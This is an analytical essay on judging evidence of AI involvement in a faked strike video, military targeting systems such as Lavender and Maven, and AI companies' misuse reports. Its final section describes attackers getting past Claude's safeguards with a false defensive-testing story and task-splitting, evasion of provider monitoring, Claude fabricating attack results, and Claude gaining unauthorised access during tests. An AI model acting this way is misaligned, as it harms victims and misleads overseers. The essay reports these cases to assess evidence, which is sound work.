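On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared a six-second black-and-white clip that looked like security camera footage. The prison gates explode just before the two-second mark. The clip spread widely, and several international news outlets broadcast it.

Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) recounts that the Israeli military confirmed the strike the same day and that Iranian authorities said 80 people had died. So investigators had to decide only whether this clip was a recording of the strike.

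Detectors were little help because many look for signs of manipulation in faces, and the clip shows a gate and an explosion. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* also excludes material without realistic faces, so even its modest accuracy figures don't apply to a clip like this. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, told ABC News Verify that the quality was "too poor for proper analysis using forensics or our models", according to the report that NZCity carried. He added that his team had doubts about the clip's authenticity. This is a good way to report an inconclusive test because it separates the result of the analysis from the expert's opinion.

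The better evidence was visual. The straight lines of a door wobble after the explosion, which solid metal should not do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that the clip contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. The Response Force corroborated the findings.

The German broadcaster DW published its verdict four days after the strike. DW's *Fact check* (2025) calls the video a "likely AI fake" in the headline and "probably generated by artificial intelligence" in the introduction. The Carnegie Endowment also described it as "likely fake" and "likely created using artificial intelligence". On the scale used by American intelligence agencies, "likely" and "probably" both mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but journalists seldom use the words so precisely.

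This wording is about right for the use of AI, but it seems too cautious about whether the clip was fake. A camera recording from 2025 should not contain images from 2021, so their presence is strong evidence that the clip was fake. They are weaker evidence of AI, because someone could have added an explosion to an old photograph with ordinary editing software. The wobbling door makes AI more likely but does not prove it. Readers would have learned more from a two-part verdict that the clip was very likely not footage of the strike and that AI had probably produced it.

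### The liar's dividend

Once people know that realistic fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". Wojciak and anlen believe such false claims are growing even faster than AI manipulation itself. They give no counts, which would be hard to produce, but their response force has found that proving footage authentic takes much more work than exposing a fake.

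*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw a response from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation, while others saw no response.

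When a scandal was reported in text, the lie raised support for the politician by roughly 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that also used video. In one of these, about 44 per cent of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw the lie. When the scandal was shown on video, calling the recording a deepfake had no significant effect in three of four comparisons. The exception was a response in November 2022 that blamed political opponents.

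Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) reached a different result in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but about 3 after the apology. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

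These two studies conflict less than they appear to. Grohmann and colleagues did not include a politician who stayed silent, and the apology may itself have lowered the ratings because it admits the offence. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence for video, but they collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common. Measuring how much the lie helps a politician now would require an experiment that uses current technology and compares lying, apologising and staying silent.

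Labelling AI videos may not stop people from doubting real ones. *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, found that those who first watched clearly labelled AI videos had more doubts about the real videos that followed than those who watched only real ones.

Jurors may be harder to mislead than voters, since they hear expert witnesses and have to discuss the evidence. The TRUE project at Swansea University staged a mock war crimes trial in London in September 2023 to study how jurors treat footage from social media. The fictional defendant was a Saudi pilot accused of bombing civilians in Yemen. According to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors’ trust*, the prosecution relied on a real video of an air strike, which a Bellingcat analyst had verified and defended under cross-examination. The researchers showed a film of the trial to mock jurors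 and analysed their deliberations.

According to Jenkins and colleagues, the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic, largely because they trusted the expert. Deepfakes were not a central concern. The jurors spent more time on whether the evidence was strong enough to convict, and some hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it could not testify.

This is only partly reassuring. The defence had built its challenge on the unknown identity of the person who filmed the video, so jurors understandably worried about that. A lawyer who had pressed the possibility of a deepfake might have prompted a different discussion. The trial also took place before the newest video generators appeared. In real courts, Jenkins and colleagues found only a few attempts to dismiss genuine recordings as possible deepfakes, none of which had succeeded. One was at the trial of Guy Reffitt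 over the attack on the US Capitol.

### What "AI-made" leaves open

AI may have made only part of a recording. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* warns that fake sound can accompany real pictures. Someone can also use AI to replace one small area of a genuine photograph, as the Response Force suspected in a case involving Nigerian officials at a conference in Tokyo. A useful report therefore states which part is synthetic and whether it changes the meaning.

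Showing that a recording was made by AI does not establish who made it. For the Evin clip, that question required a separate investigation of the accounts that spread it. Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* reports Citizen Lab's finding that an account in a coordinated network posted the clip moments after the strike began. CyberScoop describes the network as Israeli-backed. The timing suggests that someone prepared the clip in advance or worked very fast. The post links the network to the clip's early spread, but it does not prove that the person who ran the account also made the video.

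Finding that a video was made by AI also does not establish its purpose. People make synthetic videos as satire, art and advertising, and some who share them believe they are real. Saar may have known that the Evin clip was fake, or he may have thought it was real footage of a strike his government had just carried out. Messages between the people who made and distributed it could show what they intended.

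The tool is often unknown as well. A surviving watermark or credential may identify it, but the published analyses of the Evin clip rely on visual flaws that many programs could have produced and old photographs that many could have used. Investigators could answer several of these questions with records from the generator's developer.

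## What insiders and leaked documents show about military AI

Armies usually keep their targeting records secret, so outsiders learn how armies use AI to choose targets mainly from people who have worked with the software and from leaked documents. The best-known example comes from Israel's war in Gaza.

### The Lavender report

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had a system for marking people as suspected militants. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the software learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A high rating made someone a potential target. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, so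 that aircraft could bomb it.

The reporters spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They withheld the officers' names but often stated how many supported a claim, and that number varies a good deal from claim to claim.

| Claim | Basis | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| A machine rates people by their likeness to known militants | Footage and slides of a 2023 lecture, and the officers | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist; concedes a database |
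| It marked some 37,000 people | Four officers | Denies that a kill list exists; gives no figure |
| About 10 per cent of those marked were errors | Officers' account of an internal check | No answer |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each person | One officer, "B." | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, one for each figure | Assesses each strike individually |
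| The army used only unguided bombs on junior militants | Three officers | Concedes using such bombs, but in a minority of strikes |

The best document is the lecture by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the AI centre of Unit 8200, the army's main electronic intelligence unit. He described a machine that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had used it in May 2021 to find the commanders of missile squads. The army therefore had something like Lavender before the war. But he also insisted that people made the final decisions. The lecture dates from early 2023, so readers have only the testimony as evidence of what officers did after October of that year.

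The 37,000 figure and the 10 per cent error rate may not apply to the same list of people, so multiplying them may not give a reliable estimate that the army marked 3,700 people by mistake. B. described 37,000 as a peak and said that the total changed with the rating threshold for becoming a target. The error rate came from a random sample of several hundred names, which staff checked by hand about two weeks into the war. On days when officers ran out of targets, they lowered the threshold, which would normally increase the share of errors.

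What the checkers counted as correct is a bigger source of uncertainty than chance. In a sample of 300, the margin of error on a result of 90 per cent is only about three or four percentage points. One source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, complained that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term as loosely, more than 10 per cent of those marked were not fighters.

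The 20 seconds was only the time B. spent confirming that a target was male, for example by listening to his voice. Someone still had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, although B. and others described those checks as lax.

The officers disagree about dates. Several said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One, "E.", said that mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. If both accounts are exact, this bombing stopped just as the army began to rely fully on Lavender. More likely, someone's memory is off by a few weeks. The disagreement suggests that the officers had not rehearsed a common story, but it makes it harder to estimate how many deaths involved Lavender.

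+972 Magazine writes that thousands of Palestinians died "because of the AI program's decisions". This goes further than the officers' testimony, which says that commanders set the threshold, chose to strike people at home, decided how many civilians they could kill and saved the precise bombs for more important targets. Lavender seems to have let them carry out this policy on a scale that human analysts could not have matched. That is a serious allegation against the people who set the policy.

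The report also does little to connect Lavender to particular strikes. The attacks it describes in most detail, with dates and named survivors, targeted senior Hamas commanders, and +972 does not state that the software picked any of them. The officers' complaints about Lavender mostly concern junior militants.

### The military's reply and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian, which also covered the story, that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and it rejected the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

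In its published answer, the IDF concedes that the database exists, that it holds information on suspected militants and that analysts use such tools when identifying targets. An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the database's use a few days later, according to UPI (2024). The IDF did not address the sample check, the error rate, the 20 seconds or the software that tracked people to their homes. Because it published its answer without the Guardian's questions, readers can't tell what the newspaper asked and can't treat these omissions as admissions.

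Much of the reply describes what IDF directives require. A rule that analysts must check every target doesn't refute an officer's claim that his colleagues skipped the check. The denial of prediction is the weakest part, since ranking people by their similarity to known militants is a prediction about who is a militant. The denial also fits badly with the army's earlier publicity. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that another AI system, the Gospel, had helped it identify enemy combatants rapidly. The IDF may mean that no machine makes the final identification, but its reply doesn't say that.

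Later coverage added less corroboration than its volume suggests. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's story is not a second source. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations and risked breaches of the laws of war. A finding about risk needs less proof than one about what happened in a given attack. A writer in the London Review of Books described interviews conducted over several months, which would be valuable if they included people other than +972's original six sources. Nobody seems to have published Lavender's records by late 2026, so the figures still depend on the officers who spoke in 2024.

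### Microsoft's review of its own records

The same outlets had much better documents for their next major investigation, in August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters had 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained a cache of internal Microsoft documents. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) presents the joint findings for the Guardian, so the two articles again count as one investigation.

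The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, "equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio". The audio figure is a conversion at 57.5 megabytes an hour, about the size of an ordinary MP3 recording, so it shows how much audio would fit in that space rather than how much was there. +972 also acknowledges that nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The more serious claims came from human sources rather than the documents. Three Israeli intelligence sources said that officers had used the collection to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza.

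In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. But it admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, and the ministry also used other companies' clouds. After the August report, senior executives worried that staff in Israel might have concealed information from the first review, according to a Guardian extract carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

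Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence for "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

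The reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. These were good evidence of how much storage the ministry rented, where that storage was and which services it paid for, because a cloud company has to know these things about its customers. They were much poorer evidence of what the ministry had stored. Someone would have had to open the files to find out whether they were phone calls, and Microsoft refused because it promises customers privacy. An engineer's email might mention audio files, but it would not show whose voices were on them or how the army had collected them.

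The alleged link to air strikes was harder to establish. Even a full copy of the recordings would not show that an officer had listened to one and chosen a target because of it. Evidence of that would have to come from the army's targeting files or from people who took part. Records of AI services are limited in a similar way. Microsoft also sells the ministry translation, and a bill for AI does not show what anyone translated or why. OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) nevertheless calls AI's role "central to the harm", which is more than Microsoft's findings can support.

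Microsoft's emails should have been good evidence of what its staff knew. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the files were, but a spokesperson denied that the company knew of any surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not resolve this. The company had promised to publish the review's factual findings, but the summary mostly repeats what Smith had already disclosed and states that the findings "remain the same". It adds that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms.

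Microsoft may have gone further in private. Unnamed sources told the Guardian that the company had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 violated its terms by storing the surveillance data, according to another extract carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). This is believable because Microsoft cut off a valuable customer. That decision also makes it hard to accept an IDF spokesperson's statement, made after publication, that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with the IDF on data storage or processing.

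### The Minab strike and Maven

The most specific evidence about AI-assisted targeting in 2026 concerns the school in Minab. Open-source investigators could show that an American strike very likely hit the building, but not why it was targeted.

American forces used AI throughout the war with Iran. Their main system was Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that both the American and Israeli militaries used it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. None of this shows that Maven was involved in the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that investigators in the military's preliminary inquiry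 did not yet fully understand how outdated data had reached Central Command, which ran the operation.

*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the strike. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that it was one of the sites Maven recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much.

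In *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from Phoenix's Chinese-language news site 凤凰网, American officials say that an intelligence analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the use of the Iranian school site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

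This claim concerns one strike and comes from people with good reason to know what the review found. It supports AI's involvement and identifies the system as Maven, but it isn't evidence that anyone deliberately misused Maven. The AI's causal contribution is also uncertain. A person compiling a target list from the same database would have seen the same wrong label. But Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent satellite image, which would have shown a school.

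Erfan's (2026) headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, omits this uncertainty. The article itself lists old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI, citing officials involved in an unreleased review. The Pentagon had still published nothing by 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this was his own assessment, and his prominence doesn't mean he had the access that Bloomberg's unnamed sources had.

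### Judging an anonymous source

An insider's access has to match the particular claim. B. knew how long he spent on each target because he did the work, but he may have known the size of the whole list only from a briefing. Bloomberg's sources knew what the Pentagon's investigators had concluded, but they may not have been in the operations room when someone approved the strike. The phrase "people familiar with the matter" hides these differences, and an outlet can usually replace it with a short description of how the source knows.

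A source's motive affects how much weight their testimony deserves, though a source with a grievance can still be right. B. said he spoke partly because he thought the policy of killing so many Palestinians would endanger Israelis in the long run, which gave him a reason to emphasise the worst. But he also defended the machine, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another source admitted adding about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative. Such admissions are fairly persuasive because they could harm the people who make them.

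The four officers who gave the figure of 37,000 may all have heard it in the same briefing, so they may not be independent sources. Reporters can reduce this problem by interviewing people separately, asking how each learned the number and looking for a document. +972 doesn't explain how the officers learned the figure. Several of its most striking details, including the 20 seconds, come from B. alone.

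Protecting a source limits what an outlet can publish. A rank, a unit and a date may be enough for an army to identify an officer, and a leaked document can expose its source if few people had a copy. Reporters may have to paraphrase the document or leave out the source's job, which gives readers less to check. Microsoft now lets employees report concerns anonymously through an internal portal. This may reveal problems sooner, but the portal can't replace outside reporting because the company decides what to do with the reports.

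Even with these limits, an outlet can state how many people supported each claim, whether they witnessed the events, why it withheld their names and which documents its reporters read. It should also print the accused party's answer. +972 does most of this in the Lavender report, and gives readers far more information for judging its claims than the UN's Libya panel did when it cited "confidential military sources" for its account of the fighting.

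### Secrecy and the standard of proof

One argument for relying on insiders is that an army controls all the better evidence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. If investigators waited for that, any army could prevent a finding against it by refusing access. Testimony from several officers with direct experience is also better evidence than a spokesperson's account of the rules.

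Secrecy explains why other evidence is missing, which is a good reason to publish the testimony and accept what it can establish. Six officers who agree on the main points can give reasonable grounds to believe that an army relied on a system and checked its output poorly. Secrecy doesn't justify accepting weaker proof that the system chose a particular house, because it doesn't make the remaining evidence any stronger.

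Suppose Lavender supplied 60 per cent of the targets for strikes on homes in one week. If investigators know only that a bomb destroyed a house that week, there is a 60 per cent chance that Lavender had marked someone who lived there. An American intelligence analyst could call this "likely", but it would fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. An investigator who attributed every such strike to Lavender would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

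To make a stronger case, investigators need evidence that connects the software to a particular strike, such as the target file, an internal review or testimony from an officer who worked on the strike. The Minab case shows that people with this knowledge sometimes talk. In Gaza, if an officer remembered even one address and date, researchers could compare his account with casualty records and satellite images. Those sources could confirm that a bomb hit the house on that date, but researchers would still have to rely on the officer, or on a document he had kept, for the claim that Lavender had listed the target.

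## What AI companies disclose about misuse of their systems

Someone who uses a commercial AI model for a crime or an attack leaves records with the provider, the company that runs the model. Unlike sanctions panels and open-source investigators, the provider can often prove that AI was involved and which system was used. But it also decides which cases to disclose and how much of the evidence to show.

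### What a provider can see

Police sometimes obtain a provider's logs in criminal cases. A log normally contains what the user typed or uploaded and what the model wrote back. If the model worked as an agent, the log also contains the commands it ran and their results. The provider also has account data, such as an email address, payment details and the IP address behind each request. If users explain what they want, the log may be the best available evidence of their intent.

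The harm from AI misuse usually happens outside the systems that the AI company can monitor. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic believes that the group test-fired a rocket and that the test failed, because the users came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. This evidence is persuasive because people who want help with a fault have little reason to invent it, but nobody at Anthropic saw the launch. If a UN panel recovered the debris, it could confirm the test but might never learn who had written the software, or with what help.

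Logs also contain false statements. One user told Claude that he worked for an American defence manufacturer, but Anthropic thinks he was connected to a Chinese one. The model's output can also be false, for example when it includes a report of a success that never happened.

A single account can also carry requests from several people. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties. He used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners. An investigator who relied on the account name alone would have blamed a victim of the theft. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

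Some customers pay for a service under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, and Anthropic found a platform using such a service to hide requests. Others split their work across sessions so that no single session reveals its purpose, or split it among several companies. In a network of fake dating apps, Claude played most of the personas, while other companies' models made pictures and gave hired workers suggested replies. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas and at least 25,000 people who talked to them over two weeks in April 2026. It could count them because the conversations ran through Claude, but the count doesn't show how much money those people lost.

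A provider also can't monitor software that a customer builds with its model and then runs elsewhere. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform runs on the customer's own computers with other AI models, so banning the consultant did not affect it, and Anthropic can't see whom the service watches.

AI providers' records could improve the evidence about North Korean IT workers, whose leaked CVs and interview answers left it unclear how much AI they had used. If investigators could link the workers to accounts at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, they could tell from the logs whether the workers had asked ChatGPT for false CVs. They would need other evidence to establish whether an employer had hired anyone because of a false CV.

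### The GTG-1002 report

The best-known disclosure of this kind is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands. They investigated for the next ten days and labeled the group responsible GTG-1002.

The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. They divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless alone. Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, broke in where it could, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people approved the main steps.

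| Part of the claim | What Anthropic reported | What it published in support |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Attempts on roughly 30 organisations, with "a handful" of successful intrusions | Types of target, but no names |
| Harm | Theft of passwords and sensitive data | A general description of two intrusions |
| AI's involvement and the system | Claude Code carried out most of the attack | A description of each phase, with no extracts from the logs |
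| Actor | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Nothing |
| Intent | Collecting intelligence | The choice of targets and the operators' false story |
| Causal contribution | AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a speed people could not match | A description of the pace and volume of requests |

Anthropic does not explain what it counted when it estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator five to twenty minutes. People therefore did about 1 to 14 per cent of the work by time in these examples, mostly less than the 10 to 20 per cent Anthropic attributes to them. Their share would be much larger if the estimate counted important decisions, because they picked the targets, authorised the break-ins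 and approved what to steal. They had also built the framework that ran the attack, and it is unclear whether the estimate includes that work.

The pace of the requests is good evidence that a person wasn't typing them. It is weaker evidence that Claude was making the decisions, because a simple script can also send several requests a second.

In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence". The full report states the attribution as fact. Neither gives a reason, so readers can't tell whether the company relied on internet addresses, working hours, the choice of targets or secret information from a government.

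Anthropic admits that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. A log in which Claude reports a break-in therefore doesn't prove that one happened. The company writes that its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions, but doesn't explain how. The obvious way would have been to ask the affected organisations, which it had notified where it thought this appropriate.

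### Objections and corrections

According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces attackers leave behind, such as internet addresses, domain names and the hashes of malicious files. Other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces, so publishing them lets outsiders confirm an attack and sometimes connect it to a known group. Beaumont thought the report left little room for outside validation without them.

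He was right about the event and the actor, which indicators would have helped most to establish. Indicators would have helped much less to establish the AI's role, because a company under attack sees the commands that reach its servers but usually can't tell whether Claude, a script or a person produced them. Checking the figure of 80 to 90 per cent would require access to Anthropic's logs.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Anthropic agrees that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools, but argues that the way Claude combined them was new. The two disagree mainly about how much the campaign matters. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several experts doubted how autonomous the attacks were, which is a dispute about the facts. The article also says the attack "was prevented", although Anthropic had reported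 that some intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic corrected the announcement the day after publication. It had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it should have said thousands of requests, often several per second. The original figure was hundreds of times too high and made the attack look more extraordinary than it was. The company described the error openly at the foot of the page, which is what the Security Council's working group asked of sanctions panels. However, anyone who had already copied the figure would not have seen the correction.

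Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the method it documented in this campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The company was again interpreting its own logs, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Evidence in the September 2026 report

The newer report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It is more informative than the GTG-1002 report in several ways and includes indicators for many of its cases. The quality of the evidence varies widely between cases.

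| Case | Attribution | Evidence that outsiders could check | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against Ukraine and its supporters | "Consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group | Technical indicators; a Microsoft report on one of the methods | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail taken from at least eight |
| Propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | An organisation that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence | An investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | Category Four of six on a scale of public reach |
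| About 70 fake news websites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; its clients unknown | The sites' registrations and shared hosting | Category Two; 8,913 articles with little sign of readers |
| Reports on Chinese dissidents | Probably a government contractor, with "medium confidence" | The actor's methods and document formats | 15 to 30 or more news articles processed a day |
| Fake dating apps | A Chinese app studio | Domains, app names and a network address | At least 25,000 people in conversation with AI personas |

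The Central African case has the best outside support. All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic, which then found an account producing contracts, scripts and forged government documents. The tip makes the two investigations less independent, because Anthropic knew whom to look for. They still provide different evidence, since outsiders could not have seen the prompts and Anthropic could not have learned from its logs alone what the station broadcast. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see influence operations once they go live, and it uses public reporting to find out what happened next.

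Microsoft's report provides narrower corroboration. In July 2026 its security team described attackers who hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malicious software. Anthropic says its Russian-speaking user used this method. If the match is right, the two companies saw the same operation from different sides. Microsoft's report is stronger evidence that the operation took place than that AI was involved, which only Anthropic claims to have seen in its own records.

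Anthropic is often careful in how it describes the actors. In the case involving reports on dissidents, it had medium confidence that the user was a contractor rather than a state body, but high confidence that the same actor controlled two groups of accounts. This is better than giving the whole case a single confidence level, as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team did for its 2025 report on North Korea. In another case, Russian drone developers claimed to have funding from their defence ministry, which Anthropic says it cannot verify.

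The drone case also shows what provider records could add to disputes about autonomous weapons. The developers were building software that could pick targets, including people, and order a detonation without an operator. An investigator with only a wrecked drone would struggle to learn this much about how its software was meant to work. Anthropic saw the developers testing code in simulation and on circuit boards but reports no attack, so the case is evidence of what they wanted to build, but not evidence that a drone chose a target in war.

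The six-category scale measures how far propaganda spread between communities and platforms, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Anthropic also tries to assess "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm someone did with AI than without it. Uplift is the element of causal contribution, and counting the messages or lines of code that Claude produced doesn't establish it.

These disclosures do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. In one of the few wider searches it describes, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biology research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reader who saw only the report's five biological cases might have thought the activity was much worse.

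### Conflicts of interest

A company that reports misuse of its own model may gain from exaggerating, because describing an attack that a human team could not have matched also advertises the model. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the GTG-1002 report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Anthropic argued in the announcement that the abilities the attackers had used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

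Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, suspected a political motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that he told an American senator that "people who want regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies that asked for them) were manipulating the senator. LeCun had a conflict of interest too, because Meta competes with Anthropic and would have to follow any new rules. Neither man's suspicion shows that a particular statement about the attack was false.

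Companies also have an incentive to play down harm, which could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. In September, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It also judged that Claude had given only limited help to a researcher studying dangerous bird flu, partly because he had used older, weaker models. Both statements may well be true, but they suit the company, and outsiders can't check them without the logs.

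Anthropic also accuses competitors, including the Chinese AI companies Alibaba and Moonshot, of campaigns to copy Claude's abilities. It makes these attributions "with high confidence" and counts more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's case between May and July 2026. A provider can count exchanges accurately, but it has to infer who was behind thousands of accounts with false identities, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI and Google have complained of similar copying, which makes the practice more believable but doesn't support the accusation against a particular company.

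Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more weight. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the work into smaller pieces. It also reports that the model complied across many sessions in a Chinese surveillance case without anyone intervening. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have omitted these failures, but the admissions don't show which other cases Anthropic left out.

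Some readers reject such reports altogether. The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims that "cannot be verified". This is fair for the number of personas in the dating apps, which only Anthropic can count, but less fair for the apps' names and web addresses, which anyone can look up.

### Reasons for withholding detail, and ways around them

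Privacy is the most obvious reason for AI companies to withhold logs of misuse. Logs of an attack can contain the victims' stolen data, and if the attacker used a stolen account, they also contain the owner's conversations. Publishing the logs would expose these people again.

Anthropic gives a related reason in its biological cases. It withheld the names of laboratories and countries because the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed, and it does not claim that they intended harm. The precaution is sensible, but the lack of any claim about intent is hard to reconcile with the heading "biological misuse". Without evidence of intent, these are at most suspected cases, and a database that copied the heading would record them as confirmed.

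Publishing too early can also warn a suspect or damage a police investigation. After Anthropic banned the operator of one platform, he returned within days under new identities. A detailed account of how the company had recognised him would have helped him avoid a second ban. Publishing prompts that got past a model's safeguards is more directly dangerous, because other people could reuse them.

These reasons don't cover everything that Anthropic left out of the GTG-1002 report. Explaining how it calculated the 80 to 90 per cent figure would not have helped anyone carry out an attack. Publishing the evidence for its attribution might have revealed methods of detection, but the company could still have said whether it relied mainly on technical traces, the choice of targets or information from a government.

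A provider can also give sensitive evidence privately to the people best placed to use it. In the dating case, Anthropic published the apps' names and domains, but sent the details of how they had evaded store checks directly to Apple and Google. It also told other AI companies how the operators had used their models. Sharing evidence privately helps stop the fraud, but it does not help the public judge the claims unless the recipients report what they found.

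Confidential access for an outside reviewer goes further, because the reviewer can read the logs, test the company's account against them and publish a conclusion without publishing the material. Preparing for such a review can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. These were not misuse, because nobody had asked Claude to attack real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident.

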